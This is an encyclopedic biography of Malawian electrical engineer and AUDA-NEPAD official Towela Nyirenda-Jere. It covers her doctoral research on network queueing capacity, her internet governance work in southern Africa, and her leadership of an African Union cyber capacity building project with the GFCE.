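# Towela Nyirenda-Jere: Malawian engineer and African Union development official

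## Education and engineering work before NEPAD

Towela Nyirenda-Jere is a Malawian electrical engineer who works for the African Union Development Agency (AUDA-NEPAD), which coordinates and carries out development programmes across the continent. *Dr Towela Nyirenda-Jere*, an undated profile from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, lists her as head of the agency's Economic Integration Division. Before moving into development work, she wrote a doctoral thesis in Kansas on how much capacity a network needs, then taught and built networks in Malawi.

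### The African Union and its development agency

The African Union (AU) is an organisation of 55 African states. Its political bodies, chiefly the Assembly of heads of state and the Executive Council of ministers, adopt continental policies. The AU Commission, the secretariat in Addis Ababa, prepares those policies, and AUDA-NEPAD works mostly on the programmes meant to carry them out.

The New Partnership for Africa's Development (NEPAD) began as a plan and later became an organization with its own staff. Thabo Mbeki of South Africa, Olusegun Obasanjo of Nigeria and Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria were among the presidents behind its launch in 2001, according to Railways Africa's *AUDA-NEPAD Marks a Quarter-Century of Connecting Communities, Strengthening Economies and Improving Lives* (2026). According to AUDA-NEPAD's own *Africa-Wide Call for Strategic Reflections on NEPAD@25*, a secretariat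 was set up in 2002, followed in 2010 by the NEPAD Planning and Coordinating Agency (NPCA), which became AUDA-NEPAD after AU institutional reforms. Older profiles that place Nyirenda-Jere at the "NEPAD Agency" or the "NPCA" therefore refer to the same employer under an earlier name.

In February 2026 the AU Assembly, meeting in Addis Ababa, endorsed the agency's priorities for the next phase of Agenda 2063, the AU's 50-year development plan, and renewed the mandate of its chief executive, Nardos Bekele-Thomas, according to African Business' *AU Assembly endorses AUDA‑NEPAD priorities, appoints new HSGOC chair* (2026). The agency, which has to carry them out, must still find partners, money and workable projects. New African's *From vision to delivery* (2026) reports that Bekele-Thomas now regards this as the harder job, and that the agency's programme portfolio grew from $30 million to more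 than $300 million in four years. The article ran in the magazine's section for partners, so the figure is best read as the agency's own.

The division of labour is not strict. One of Nyirenda-Jere's earlier NEPAD posts covered infrastructure policy, law and regulation, according to iWeek's *Dr. Towela Nyirenda-Jere*, an undated speaker profile from a South African internet conference. But holding a senior job at AUDA-NEPAD does not by itself show that someone drafted a given AU policy.

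### Degrees and professional qualifications

The most exact account of Nyirenda-Jere's training is her short biography at the end of the journal article *Capacity requirements of traffic handling schemes in multi-service networks* (Nyirenda-Jere, Frost and Akar, 2004). She received an MSc in electrical engineering from the University of Kansas in 1996, then joined the American telephone company Sprint as a member of technical staff. In its Technology Planning and Integration group, she worked on traffic management, which she later studied for her doctorate. In 1997 she returned to the university as a research assistant at its Information and Telecommunication Technology Center. She received her PhD in electrical engineering in 2001, and her dissertation is dated October of that year.

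The 2004 article and the profiles by iWeek and RUSI go back no further than her MSc and do not name her first degree or the university where she took it.

She also holds a diploma in financial management from the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) and the Project Management Professional certificate from the Project Management Institute in the United States. No profile gives a date for either. She probably earned both before her master's degree in contemporary diplomacy, because *Towela Nyirenda-Jere*, an early profile from the African School on Internet Governance (AfriSIG), lists them but not the degree, which appears in later profiles. She belongs to the Malawi Institution of Engineers and the IEEE, the international engineers' association.

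### The doctoral research: what sharing a queue costs

In the early internet, routers treated all packets alike, and engineers dealt with congestion by adding bandwidth. This approach became harder to justify once telephone calls, video, e-mail and web pages began to share the same lines. A delay of a fraction of a second makes a phone call worse but does not matter for an e-mail. *Quality of service* is the level of performance an operator promises for a particular kind of traffic. In Nyirenda-Jere's work, it meant a limit on delay from one end of the network to the other.

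An operator can meet such ceilings with a very large network and simple routers, or with a smaller network whose routers sort the traffic. Nyirenda-Jere, in *Impact of Traffic Aggregation on Network Capacity and Quality of Service*, the slides of her thesis, asked how large the difference in capacity is when performance stays the same. She compared three ways of handling *flows*, a flow being the stream of packets that belongs to one call or one download:

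- **Aggregate handling** puts every packet into a single queue, first in, first out. Engineers call this best effort.
- **Semi-aggregate handling** sorts packets into a few classes. Her model had a real-time class for voice and video and another class for e-mail and the web. She tested class-based queueing, which reserves part of the link for each class, and priority queueing, which always serves the real-time class first.
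- **Per-flow handling** gives every flow its own guaranteed rate, through a method called weighted fair queueing. It uses capacity most sparingly and demands the most complicated traffic management.

She published the work with Victor Frost, the Kansas professor who directed the research centre, and Nail Akar of Bilkent University in Ankara, who had worked in Sprint's planning group in 1999 and 2000. A grant from Sprint paid for the research, as Nyirenda-Jere, Frost and Akar (2001) acknowledged in a conference paper.

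For the comparison she used *network calculus*, a method for working out the longest delay a packet can meet. It starts from a cap on what a source may send. No more than σ + ρt may arrive in any period of length t, where σ is the largest burst allowed and ρ is a steady rate. The analyst compares this cap with the minimum the link will serve in the same period, which is Ct for a plain queue on a link of capacity C. If the two are drawn as curves on one graph, the maximum delay is the widest horizontal gap between them, which is σ/C for the plain queue. To keep the delay under a limit D, an operator therefore needs a capacity of σ/D. The method doesn't depend on guesses about traffic statistics, but it does require equipment at the entrance to the network that holds each source to its cap.

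Two traffic types from the 2004 article are enough for a worked example on a single link. A voice call averages 0.064 megabits per second (Mbps), sends bursts of 64 bytes in 64-byte packets, and has a delay limit of 20 milliseconds. A web session averages 1 Mbps and has a longer delay limit of 500 milliseconds, but its bursts reach 40,960 bytes, in packets of up to 1,500 bytes.

With per-flow handling, each flow needs the larger of two rates: its average rate, or the rate that clears one burst and one packet within the time limit. Clearing the call's 128 bytes in 20 milliseconds takes about 0.05 Mbps, so the call needs its higher average rate of 0.064 Mbps. Clearing the web session's 42,460 bytes in half a second takes 0.68 Mbps, so the session needs its higher average rate of 1 Mbps. Together they need 1.064 Mbps.

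In a single queue, a voice packet can arrive right behind a web burst. The link must then clear both bursts, 41,024 bytes, within the call's 20-millisecond limit, which takes 16.4 Mbps, about 15 times as much. All traffic in the queue has to meet the strictest delay limit. Dividing traffic into classes reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a video call with 8,000-byte bursts and a 50-millisecond limit shares a class with the voice call, it must also clear in 20 milliseconds. The pair then needs 3.4 Mbps, compared with about 1.6 Mbps under separate guarantees.

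Nyirenda-Jere and colleagues scaled this up to networks in which edge nodes feed traffic into a core of fast backbone routers. Their main case had 60 edge nodes and 20 core routers, each core router linked directly to all the others, with voice taking 45% of each edge link. The table gives the total capacity required when the edge and core use the same method, measured in OC-3 links (standard optical lines of about 155 Mbps).

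| Handling | Queueing method | OC-3 links needed | Multiple of per-flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-flow | Weighted fair queueing | 107 | 1 |
| Semi-aggregate | Priority queueing | 149 | 1.4 |
| Semi-aggregate | Class-based queueing | 256 | 2.4 |
| Aggregate | First in, first out | 2,318 | 21.7 |

Using a single queue in only one part of the network lost roughly half of the saving or more. The network needed 1,212 links with per-flow handling in the core and a single queue at the edge, and 1,497 with the reverse arrangement. The loss depended heavily on the mix of traffic. With per-flow handling at the edge, a single-queue core needed about nine OC-3s per link when voice made up 5% of the load, but less than one when voice made up 85%, because there was little bursty traffic to speed up.

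The paper concluded that, on capacity alone, there was no significant difference between sorting by class and sorting by flow. The choice was in dispute at the time, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards, had defined both a per-flow scheme, Integrated Services, and a class-based one, Differentiated Services. The result suggested that operators could use the simpler scheme without prohibitive bandwidth costs. "No significant difference" is a generous description, though, because the paper used it to mean within the same order of magnitude, and paying for 256 links instead of 107 would be a noticeable expense for an operator. The gap also widened as networks became more spread out. With per-flow handling at the edge, a class-based core needed 2.8 times the capacity of a per-flow core when the longest route through the core was one hop between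 routers, and 6.2 times when it was ten hops.

The single queue also needed the largest increase in capacity as traffic grew. Assuming that voice traffic grew by 15% a year and web traffic by 100%, the paper projected that over five years the required core capacity would double with per-flow handling, quadruple with either class-based method and rise almost ninefold with a single queue.

She also tested in her thesis how uncertainty about the delay limits affects the capacity required. With a single queue, the voice limit accounted for about 85% of the variance in capacity, so it is the limit an operator running one queue most needs to know accurately. With per-flow handling, e-mail and web traffic accounted for most of the variance.

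All of these figures are calculated worst cases, and the 2004 article included no packet-by-packet simulation of a network. The article acknowledges that worst-case bounds may make links look emptier than they would be in practice, but argues that this should do little harm to a comparison of ratios. That is reasonable if the bounds are about equally loose for every method. Nyirenda-Jere's results show how much bandwidth the sorting saves, but she did not compare the complexity of the sorting with the cost of capacity, which she listed among her lessons learned as a "non-trivial task".

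### Teaching and building networks in Malawi

In March 2002, a few months after finishing her doctorate, Nyirenda-Jere joined the Malawi Polytechnic as a senior lecturer. The Polytechnic was then part of the University of Malawi, which is why some profiles name the university instead. According to iWeek, she lectured there from 2002 to 2005 in telecommunications, information technology and control systems. Her biography in the 2004 article also lists the use of information technology in developing countries as a research interest, which her thesis had not covered.

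While still lecturing, she served as a United Nations Volunteer attached to the Cisco Networking Academy in Malawi. Through the academy, the American equipment maker Cisco supplies colleges with courses on setting up and maintaining computer networks. The 2004 biography describes the placement as current, but no profile records how long it lasted or whether she taught, trained instructors or ran the programme. She was also a facilitator for InterAction, a British Council leadership programme, though her profiles don't give the date.

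Her move into business overlapped with her teaching. From 2004 to 2007 she was technical director of ICT Networks Ltd, a company in Blantyre that designed and installed computer networks. Of her posts before NEPAD, this was the closest to the infrastructure work she took up later. According to her iWeek profile, she managed several large installations for banks, academic institutions and public bodies, but the profile doesn't name the clients or give the projects' sizes or budgets.

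She returned to the Malawi Polytechnic as projects coordinator, her last job before NEPAD according to iWeek and AfriSIG. Neither source gives the job's dates or duties. If she started after leaving ICT Networks, it was in 2007 or later.

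## Internet governance work at NEPAD

Nyirenda-Jere joined NEPAD around 2010 and worked at first on internet governance, the rules, institutions and negotiations that decide how the internet is run, including who hands out domain names, how networks connect across borders and which laws apply to privacy and crime online. Much of her work involved the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit that coordinates domain names and numerical internet addresses, and the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual United Nations meeting where governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society groups discuss internet policy without making binding decisions.

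### Joining the e-Africa Programme

Nyirenda-Jere probably joined NEPAD between 2009 and 2011, though none of her profiles gives a starting date. In *A Child is a Child is a Child*, an undated essay for the children's rights charity 5Rights, she writes that after working in academia and business she took a year off in 2008 and spent it on leadership training. The earliest dated source that places her at NEPAD is DiploFoundation's *EU/ACP Book of Abstracts* (2011), which lists her as programmes manager of the e-Africa Programme, responsible for devising new projects that use information and communication technology (ICT) for development.

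The e-Africa Programme was NEPAD's ICT team. Digital Sense Africa's *Meet some MAG members* (2014) lists its four areas of work:

- broadband infrastructure
- digital skills and capacity development
- online applications and services
- "enabling environment, governance and partnerships", which took in policy and regulation

Nyirenda-Jere managed the digital skills and internet governance projects and looked for new partners, according to AfriSIG. Edmund Katiti was the programme's acting head in August 2013.

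She was still programmes manager in June 2014, when she presented a draft continental ICT strategy at the Africa Internet Summit. Her slides, *Comprehensive ICT Strategy for Africa* (2014), set the goal of affordable broadband for half of Africa's population by 2024. They also proposed an African ICT development fund, common research centres and wider African participation in internet governance. African ICT ministers had requested the strategy in Khartoum in 2012 and assigned it jointly to the AU Commission, NEPAD, the African Development Bank, a UN commission and several regional bodies. It is unclear from the talk how much of the draft she wrote.

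By 9 November 2015 she had moved to NEPAD's Regional Integration, Infrastructure and Trade Programme as a principal programme officer. That is the date of a profile of her on the *South Africa* page of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society groups concerned with internet policy. Her main subject was now infrastructure policy and regulation, and internet governance became one part of a wider job.

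### Training as a policy specialist

Her engineering degrees had not covered diplomacy or public policy, and she studied both while working. She graduated from the first class of the Next Generation Leaders programme run by the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that promotes an open internet. In February 2010 ICANN (2010) listed her among the fellows it was supporting to attend its Nairobi meeting. She also attended the European summer school on internet governance, which later became a model for the African school.

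That year she took the internet governance programme of DiploFoundation, a training organisation based in Malta and Switzerland. Participants learned basic concepts from March to May, took advanced courses in June and July and did policy research from September to December. Nyirenda-Jere asked whether the way a government divides responsibility for ICT among its ministries affects the success of development projects. She planned to compare three projects in each of at least five sub-Saharan countries. The abstract in the 2011 book reports only a preliminary study, which linked differences between countries partly to the structure of their ministries.

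She went on to a master's degree in contemporary diplomacy at the University of Malta, offered with DiploFoundation, and specialised in internet governance. For her dissertation, *Structuring of regional Internet Governance Forums in Africa* (2015), she studied how the design of Africa's regional forums affected their influence on policy. She found that their structures differed because they had been formed in different ways, and that the later forums, one of which she had helped to set up, had learned from the early ones in East and West Africa.

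### The Southern Africa Internet Governance Forum

The idea for a southern African forum came from a DiploFoundation workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, in October 2010, where participants called for one so that southern Africans could take part in decisions about the internet. NEPAD led the committee that set up the forum. The ICT ministers of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), the region's economic bloc, endorsed the plan in June 2011.

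NEPAD, APC and the Southern Africa NGO Network (SANGONeT) convened the first meeting in Johannesburg on 1–3 September 2011, with South Africa's communications department as host. It was meant to prepare the region for that month's global IGF in Nairobi, and APC expected participants from all fifteen countries of the region. (Nyirenda-Jere's own 2015 paper gives 2012 as the launch year, evidently a slip, since it adds that no meeting took place in 2012.)

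In their communiqué, participants in the Southern Africa Internet Governance Forum (2011) asked governments to build national broadband backbones, adopt the newer IPv6 address system, set up emergency teams to respond to computer attacks and teach children about online safety. They also backed a ".africa" domain under African ownership.

Seven SADC member states sent delegates to the second forum, in Luanda in August 2013, according to SADC's *Media Statement on the 2nd Southern Africa Internet Governance Forum (SAIGF)* (2013). Regulators, companies and civil society groups also attended. Delegates endorsed a NEPAD project to map who makes decisions about the internet in each country. They saw it as a first step towards giving outside groups a defined role. Forums followed in Malawi in 2014 and Zimbabwe in 2015, but there was none in 2016.

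Nyirenda-Jere assessed the forum's results in *Southern Africa Internet Governance Forum (SAIGF)* (2017), a chapter in GISWatch, an annual collection of reports on the information society. The founders had deliberately tied the forum to SADC, where new policy normally goes through a closed meeting of senior officials before it reaches ministers. They hoped official backing would give the forum's ideas a way into that process. The link worked in that a report from each forum went onto the ministers' agenda, but the instructions that came back were mostly about running the forum and creating national ones.

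The regional forum's clearest result was the growth of national forums. Two SADC countries had one when the regional forum began, and Malawi, Mozambique, South Africa, Zimbabwe and Namibia had added theirs by 2017. Nyirenda-Jere credits the regional forum with encouraging this growth. Another influence was a call for national forums that African ICT ministers made in Khartoum in 2012.

She was frank about the forum's failures, although she had helped to start it. The founders had assumed that other groups would follow once governments joined, but companies and universities largely stayed away. Governments had reserved seats, and discussion was more guarded than at the global IGF. The forum relied on donors, chiefly the Open Society Initiative for Southern Africa, and lost NEPAD's start-up support after 2014. Nobody tracked whether anyone acted on its recommendations.

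Nyirenda-Jere proposed that each forum pick a few recommendations and name someone responsible for each. Some people in the field object that this would turn a place for open discussion into a decision-making body. She answered that forums without tangible results would come to seem irrelevant. The SADC forum's experience supports her, since it had produced long lists of recommendations with no means of following them up.

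### The African School on Internet Governance

The African School on Internet Governance is an annual five-day residential course. It aims to give Africans from government, business, civil society and the technical community enough knowledge and confidence to take part in internet policy debates. NEPAD and APC set it up, and the AU Commission and the African IGF joined as partners in 2015.

The Internet Governance Forum's profile of Nyirenda-Jere says she "contributed to launching" the School, while AfriSIG says she "co-founded" it. According to AfriSIG's history, the idea came from Titi Akinsanmi, a Nigerian internet policy expert at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. In mid-2012 Akinsanmi took a concept note and part of the funding to Emilar Vushe Gandhi and Anriette Esterhuysen of APC and to Nyirenda-Jere at NEPAD. The history lists all four as "AfriSIG founders", so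 "co-founded" is accurate.

The first School took place in Durban in July 2013, just before an ICANN meeting in the same city. It drew more than 300 applications in about two weeks, and by 2016 the number had passed 800. Budlender, in *The African School on Internet Governance*, a follow-up study for APC, counted the participants in the first four years, leaving out teaching staff:

| Year | Place | Participants | Women |
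|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Durban | 28 | 13 |
| 2014 | Mauritius | 39 | 16 |
| 2015 | Addis Ababa | 32 | 17 |
| 2016 | Durban | 41 | 21 |
| Total | | 140 | 67 |

South Africa supplied 31 of the 140 and Malawi three.

Budlender sent out a questionnaire in early 2017 and received 42 replies, 31 from the School's 140 former participants and the rest from people who had attended as teaching staff. Before attending, 15 of the respondents had spoken at or moderated an internet governance event, and afterwards 34 had. The number heavily involved in organising such events rose from four to 24. Respondents said they had learned most from the practical exercise and least from lectures. These figures probably overstate the School's effect, because most participants did not reply and those still active in the field had more reason to. Some respondents would also have taken on bigger roles as their careers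 advanced, even without the course.

The School has continued since NEPAD stopped being an organiser. APC's *Tracer study of seven rounds of AfriSIG (2013-2019)* names APC as the organiser, in partnership with the AU Commission and the African IGF. AfriSIG lists a 2026 edition.

### The online course and the experts database

In July 2014 NEPAD offered an online course on internet governance as a cheaper way to reach more people than a residential school, which could take only about 40 a year. TMCnet's *Applications Open for Online Course on Internet Governance* (2014) announced it, and applicants sent their questions to Nyirenda-Jere. Her *Call for applications for Online Training* describes a free eight-week course in English that required at least eight hours a week and combined guided sessions with independent study.

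The course covered domain names, broadband policy, cybersecurity, privacy and network neutrality, the principle that operators should treat all traffic alike. It used African case studies and asked participants to apply the lessons to their own countries. Its intended audience included government officials, members of parliament, activists, students and journalists. The e-Africa Programme ran the course and named no partner. No enrolment or completion figures have been found, so its reach is unknown.

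iWeek lists the development of an online database of ICT experts among the milestones of her NEPAD work, but does not give a date, a partner or the number of experts in it.

### Roles at ICANN and the Internet Governance Forum

Governments advise ICANN on public policy through its Governmental Advisory Committee. The committee included more than 100 governments and international bodies by 2005, according to its chair in *The ICANN Governmental Advisory Committee* (2005). It sends its advice to ICANN's board after each meeting. The *GAC Communiqué* (2012) from Prague, for instance, told the board to prevent a repeat of the low number of applications from developing countries for new domains. The board can reject the committee's advice, but ICANN's bylaws require it to give reasons and look for a solution that both sides can accept.

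Observers can attend the committee's meetings and speak, but they have no vote. Nyirenda-Jere "advocated for and obtained" this status for NEPAD, according to the Internet Governance Forum's profile, and she then represented the agency there. The profile gives no date, but NEPAD was not among the five new observers the committee welcomed in Prague in June 2012, so it must have joined at another meeting. The AU Commission became a full member in Prague. Observer status gave NEPAD direct access to the discussions, while the AU already had, or would soon have, full membership through the Commission.

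Nyirenda-Jere served on the IGF's Multistakeholder Advisory Group in 2014 and 2015, when the forum met in Istanbul and then in João Pessoa, Brazil. The group advises the UN on preparations for each annual forum, including its themes. Its members come from governments, business, civil society, universities and the technical community, but serve in a personal capacity. The group had 56 members in 2012, according to CircleID (2012). Her profiles do not describe what she argued for in the group.

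She was concerned at the time about African participation. Africans made up about a tenth of attendees at the global forum in an average year. In 2014, she and Enrico Calandro of the think tank Research ICT Africa were the contacts for a *Survey on Participation In Internet Governance from an African Perspective*.

### Her views on how Africa should govern the internet

Nyirenda-Jere set out her position most fully in *Internet development and Internet governance in Africa* (2015), a paper she wrote with Biru for the Internet Society. They defended the *multistakeholder* model, in which governments make internet policy together with companies, engineers, academics and civil society. They argued that no single treaty, law or technical fix could settle questions such as privacy, cost and cybersecurity, because the knowledge needed was spread across all these groups.

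They argued that undersea cables had solved only part of the access problem. Africa's international bandwidth had grown twentyfold between 2009 and 2014, yet only about a fifth of Africans were online. Broadband cost 15.7% of average income in Kenya and 60.4% in Ethiopia, compared with less than 2% in most of Europe. One cause was that traffic between African countries, and often within one country, still travelled through Europe or the United States. They wanted more internet exchange points, where local providers pass traffic directly to one another. Studies in Kenya and Nigeria had found that such exchanges saved over $1 million a year in international transit costs.

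Nyirenda-Jere and Biru also wanted African countries to train more specialists who could build and maintain networks. They thought ICT should be taught first as a discipline in its own right, and only then as a tool for other fields. Most national strategies promised training, but most governments fell short, which left the continent dependent on outside experts.

The paper's evidence on cables and exchange points is stronger than its evidence for the multistakeholder model. It credited part of the growth in internet use since 2005 to stronger African internet institutions and the new regional and national forums. But it did not compare countries with and without such forums, and cheaper mobile phones and new cables could explain much of the growth. The Internet Society, which published the paper, also campaigns for the multistakeholder model.

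In her later essay for 5Rights, where she is a trustee, Nyirenda-Jere gave more weight to protection. She wrote that she had worked for years on people's rights online without thinking about children's. In many African families, she argued, children have the freedoms their parents allow, but parents have much less control online. Governments were so focused on getting people connected that they had neglected privacy and child safety, and usually made policy only after a problem appeared. She urged governments to treat data protection as a condition for trade between African countries, since people will not buy and sell online unless they trust the transaction.

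## Leading infrastructure and cybersecurity work at AUDA-NEPAD

By October 2021 Nyirenda-Jere had risen from programme officer to head of AUDA-NEPAD's Economic Integration Division. Her best-documented work as a manager is a cybersecurity project with the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), an international body that coordinates help for countries with weak defences against cyberattacks. Her division also covered infrastructure and energy, but her work in those areas is poorly documented.

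### Her posts as a division head

In an undated speaker profile, the Africa CEO Forum, a business conference, lists her as a principal programme officer who "currently leads the Division in an acting capacity". The profile uses the name AUDA-NEPAD, so it must date from after July 2018, when, according to the GFCE, the AU Assembly decided to create the agency. She was still working on infrastructure policy, law and regulation, as she had been since at least 2015.

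AUDA-NEPAD's *Africa Cyber Capacity Building*, a news item of 12 October 2021, gives her title as "Head of Economic Integration", without "acting". Short news items often shorten titles, so the agency may have confirmed her in the post after that date.

In 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the European Union's own institutions, introduced her in its interview series *20 Talks* under a different title, "Head of Infrastructure, Digitalisation and Energy Division". This was probably the same job under a new or more descriptive name, since RUSI calls her head of Economic Integration but describes her as leading teams in almost the same areas, namely infrastructure development, energy, digitalisation and cybersecurity. The agency could instead have split the old division and given her part of it, but no announcement of either change has been found.

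The division's purpose, according to RUSI, is to run major programmes that advance regional integration under Agenda 2063. These programmes aim to make it easier for goods, people, electricity and data to cross African borders. Nyirenda-Jere probably reported to Amine Idriss Adoum, whom the GFCE (2024) identified in November 2024 as the agency's director of economy, infrastructure, trade, industrialisation and regional integration. His brief covered all of her division's work, but no source describes the reporting line.

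The latest dated evidence of her as a division head is from 2024, and it is unclear whether she still led a division in 2026. In May 2026, Armien Chad Henricks spoke at a NEPAD anniversary event in Cape Town as the agency's "head of infrastructure, governance and partnerships", according to West's *Call for swift action on African economic integration from AUDA-NEPAD*. Henricks may have succeeded her, or the agency may have divided the work differently, since that title leaves out energy and digitalisation.

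### Cross-border infrastructure

AUDA-NEPAD's cross-border work includes its One-Stop Border Post programme. At an ordinary crossing, a lorry driver clears customs and immigration when leaving one country and again when entering the next. At a one-stop post, officers from both countries work side by side, so the driver stops once. This requires new laws as well as new buildings, because one country's officers have to apply its rules inside the other country.

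The programme began with a single crossing at Chirundu, between Zambia and Zimbabwe, in 2009. West reported that by May 2026 it had 32 working posts and 85 more in preparation. These figures don't show how much waiting time the posts save. Progress elsewhere was slower. Speakers in Cape Town blamed mismatched regulations for delaying projects and holding up trade at borders. Delegates pointed to a 250-kilometre railway between Kenya and Somalia that was 12 years late. Trade between African countries made up only 15% of their total trade.

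No source links Nyirenda-Jere by name to the border programme, though her specialism in infrastructure law fits it well. Her GFCE board profile credits her with developing, coordinating and carrying out cross-border projects in energy, ICT, water and transport, but names none of them. No source describes a specific role for her in the Programme for Infrastructure Development in Africa, the AU's main list of priority cross-border projects.

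Bekele-Thomas, AUDA-NEPAD's chief executive, told the Cape Town audience that 90% of the agency's funding came from global development funds, and asked why African countries were not paying for more of their own projects. The cybersecurity project that Nyirenda-Jere led also relied on a donor.

### The AU-GFCE project

*Cyber capacity building* means helping states gain the skills, laws and institutions they need for cybersecurity. The Dutch government launched the GFCE in 2015 to connect countries that need such help with those that can provide it. Governments, companies, universities and charities belong to it. At the end of 2023 it had 93 members and 120 partners, according to the GFCE (2025).

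More than 40 African countries took part in the GFCE's 2019 annual meeting in Addis Ababa. The GFCE (2021) then announced a two-year project with the AU Commission, supported by the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. The announcement began with digital finance. Services such as mobile payments can reach people banks do not serve, but also expose them to online crime, and a country without a cybercrime law or an emergency response team struggles to protect them. The GFCE did not publish the size of the grant.

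According to the March 2021 announcement, the AU Commission and the GFCE's secretariat shared responsibility for coordinating the project. By October AUDA-NEPAD had taken the Commission's place, which explains how Nyirenda-Jere came to lead the project's implementation "on behalf of the African Union", in the words of her GFCE board profile. Martin Koyabe managed the project for the GFCE, so she led the African partner's side.

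The GFCE (2021) planned the work in four six-month phases:

| Phase | Dates | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | November 2020 – April 2021 | Identify countries' needs, existing projects and people to train |
| Development | May – October 2021 | Write online training modules |
| Learning | November 2021 – April 2022 | Bring participants together and release the modules |
| Sustainment | May – October 2022 | Hold a second meeting and match requests for help with organisations able to meet them |

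The project ran longer than planned. The GFCE (2024) dates the Gates grant from September 2020 to December 2023, and Koyabe later called it a three-year project.

The project team contacted 54 AU member states and asked each to list its priorities and nominate experts. By November 2021 all but three had responded, though only about 23 had sent both priorities and nominations, according to GFCE's *Africa Cyber Expert (ACE) Community Consultation Meeting* (2021). The team sorted the answers into five main areas: national strategy and diplomacy, incident response, legislation, skills and awareness, and technical standards.

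Most countries wanted to set up or strengthen a computer emergency response team, which handles attacks on a country's networks and warns others about them. They also wanted more trained staff and greater public awareness. Interest in diplomacy over how states should behave online was growing.

The survey gave the project a better starting point than a standard course designed elsewhere, but fewer than half of the member states had sent in priorities by then. Most of the nominated experts also worked in emergency response teams, which may have helped move those teams up the list of priorities. The experts asked for access to country data to be restricted, which was reasonable because a list of a state's weaknesses would be useful to an attacker.

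The nominated specialists formed the Africa Cyber Experts (ACE) community. They advised on the training and were meant to pass on requests from their own countries. Twenty-seven of them, from 16 countries, took part in the November 2021 meeting in The Hague. By the end of the project, the network had grown to more than 80 experts from over 37 member states, according to Koyabe's summary for the GFCE. GFCE's *Africa*, an undated page about its work on the continent, puts active membership above 300. On the same page, GFCE asks existing members to register again so it can update its records, which suggests that the larger figure may include people who have dropped out.

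The project produced online training modules on eight priority subjects. DiploFoundation, where Nyirenda-Jere had studied internet governance a decade earlier, worked on their design. The modules were meant to combine good practice, African case studies and interviews with experts, and end with questions and a certificate. English and French came first, and Portuguese, Spanish and Swahili were among the languages considered for later.

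The experts wanted small files that people could download and use offline, because connections in many places were poor or expensive. The project also planned courses on explaining the value of cybersecurity to politicians and on bringing more women into its leadership. No figures have been found for how many people completed any of the training.

### The coordination committee and the Africa Agenda

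Several donors and agencies were already running cybersecurity projects in Africa, often without knowing what the others were doing. The project therefore set up the Africa Cyber Capacity Building Coordination Committee, which Nyirenda-Jere chairs. According to AUDA-NEPAD, she told members at the first meeting, held online on 14 September 2021, that the success of this and other projects depended on their commitment.

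The committee's job is to oversee projects, suggest new ones, approve work plans and reports, and help projects reach African organisations. Its members include regional economic blocs, the African police organisation AFRIPOL, a UN commission and AFRINIC, which distributes internet addresses in Africa. According to GFCE's *Global Cyber Expertise Magazine* (2022), it had almost thirty member institutions by September 2022, and AUDA-NEPAD and the AU Commission shared the chair and co-chair positions.

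This gave African institutions a say over work that a foreign foundation paid for and a secretariat in The Hague helped to run. The arrangement was weaker as a check on the project, because AUDA-NEPAD was carrying out the work while also chairing the body that approved the project's reports.

The committee's most ambitious task was the Africa Agenda on Cyber Capacity Building, a multi-year plan to identify the continent's main needs, attract money for them and stop donors from paying for the same thing twice. Members discussed it in Accra in March 2022. A team of four wrote the draft under Moctar Yedaly, the GFCE's Africa director, and the committee then commented on it. Nyirenda-Jere's board profile says she "supported the development" of the agenda, which fits her role as committee chair but does not show that she wrote it.

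According to the same profile, African ICT ministers adopted the agenda in 2023. They met in Addis Ababa on 23 November that year, with AUDA-NEPAD present. The minutes, the African Union's *Cinquième session ordinaire du Comité technique spécialisé de l'Union africaine* (2023), do not name the agenda in their main text. They record that ministers approved their experts' report without amendment and adopted a declaration, so the agenda probably passed as part of one of these.

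A week later, organisers presented it at the first Global Conference on Cyber Capacity Building, in Accra. It called for African states and donors to work as partners on needs the states had identified, according to GFCE's *GC3B Summary Report* (2024). The conference also produced the Accra Call, a separate list of 16 voluntary actions endorsed by more than 60 governments and organisations.

The GFCE launched its Africa Hub at the same conference to carry on the project's work. The hub coordinates projects, shares advice and helps governments find expertise or funding. Yedaly became its director and Koyabe a senior adviser. Nyirenda-Jere supported its establishment, according to her board profile. In November 2024 the hub and AUDA-NEPAD announced a further partnership to set up emergency response teams and find lasting funding, with Adoum representing the agency.

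### Evidence of results

No independent evaluation of the AU-GFCE project has been found. The Paris Peace Forum's *AU-GFCE Collaboration project* (2021) is a listing in a showcase of international projects, and the forum chose the project while its training was still in development. The published results are counts of experts, modules and meetings, and they come mostly from the GFCE, on whose foundation board Nyirenda-Jere sits. To show that the project made countries safer, an evaluator would need to know whether participating countries set up response teams or passed laws sooner than they would have without it.

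Participants at the Accra conference acknowledged that the whole field lacked a consistent way to measure improvements in cybersecurity, according to the GFCE. There was one possible sign of practical follow-up in Sierra Leone, which had nominated experts to the network. In 2023 its government planned a national assessment of cyber skills with help from the GFCE's matching service, which the project had encouraged countries to use. But this was only a plan, and the GFCE did not attribute it to the project.

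At the GFCE's 2021 meeting, the technology law scholar Nnenna Ifeanyi-Ajufo, an outside critic of the approach, argued that Africa's needs could never be the same as Europe's and that people often saw Western help in the light of colonialism. Digital Watch's *GFCE 2021* (2021) reported that governments also treated cybersecurity as a matter of national security and distrusted most civil society groups. The needs survey and the African-led committee partly met the objection about Africa's needs but did less about the distrust, since governments nominated the experts.

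After the project's main work was over, Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024) argued that Africa would continue to struggle to build cybersecurity capacity unless it had a clear strategy for dealing with outside powers. The think tank feared that competing partners in the West, Russia and China would divide African policy more than they helped it. It saw a ratified Malabo Convention, the AU's 2014 treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, as a useful basis for a common position.

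### Privacy and advisory roles

For its twentieth anniversary, the EDPS released 20 video interviews in 2024 with guests from law, technology, politics and the arts. Nyirenda-Jere discussed privacy developments in Africa, according to the EDPS's award entry, *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2024* (2024). She argued that people should have the same privacy online as they want offline. The EDPS introduced her with that line, and no transcript of the rest of the interview has been found.

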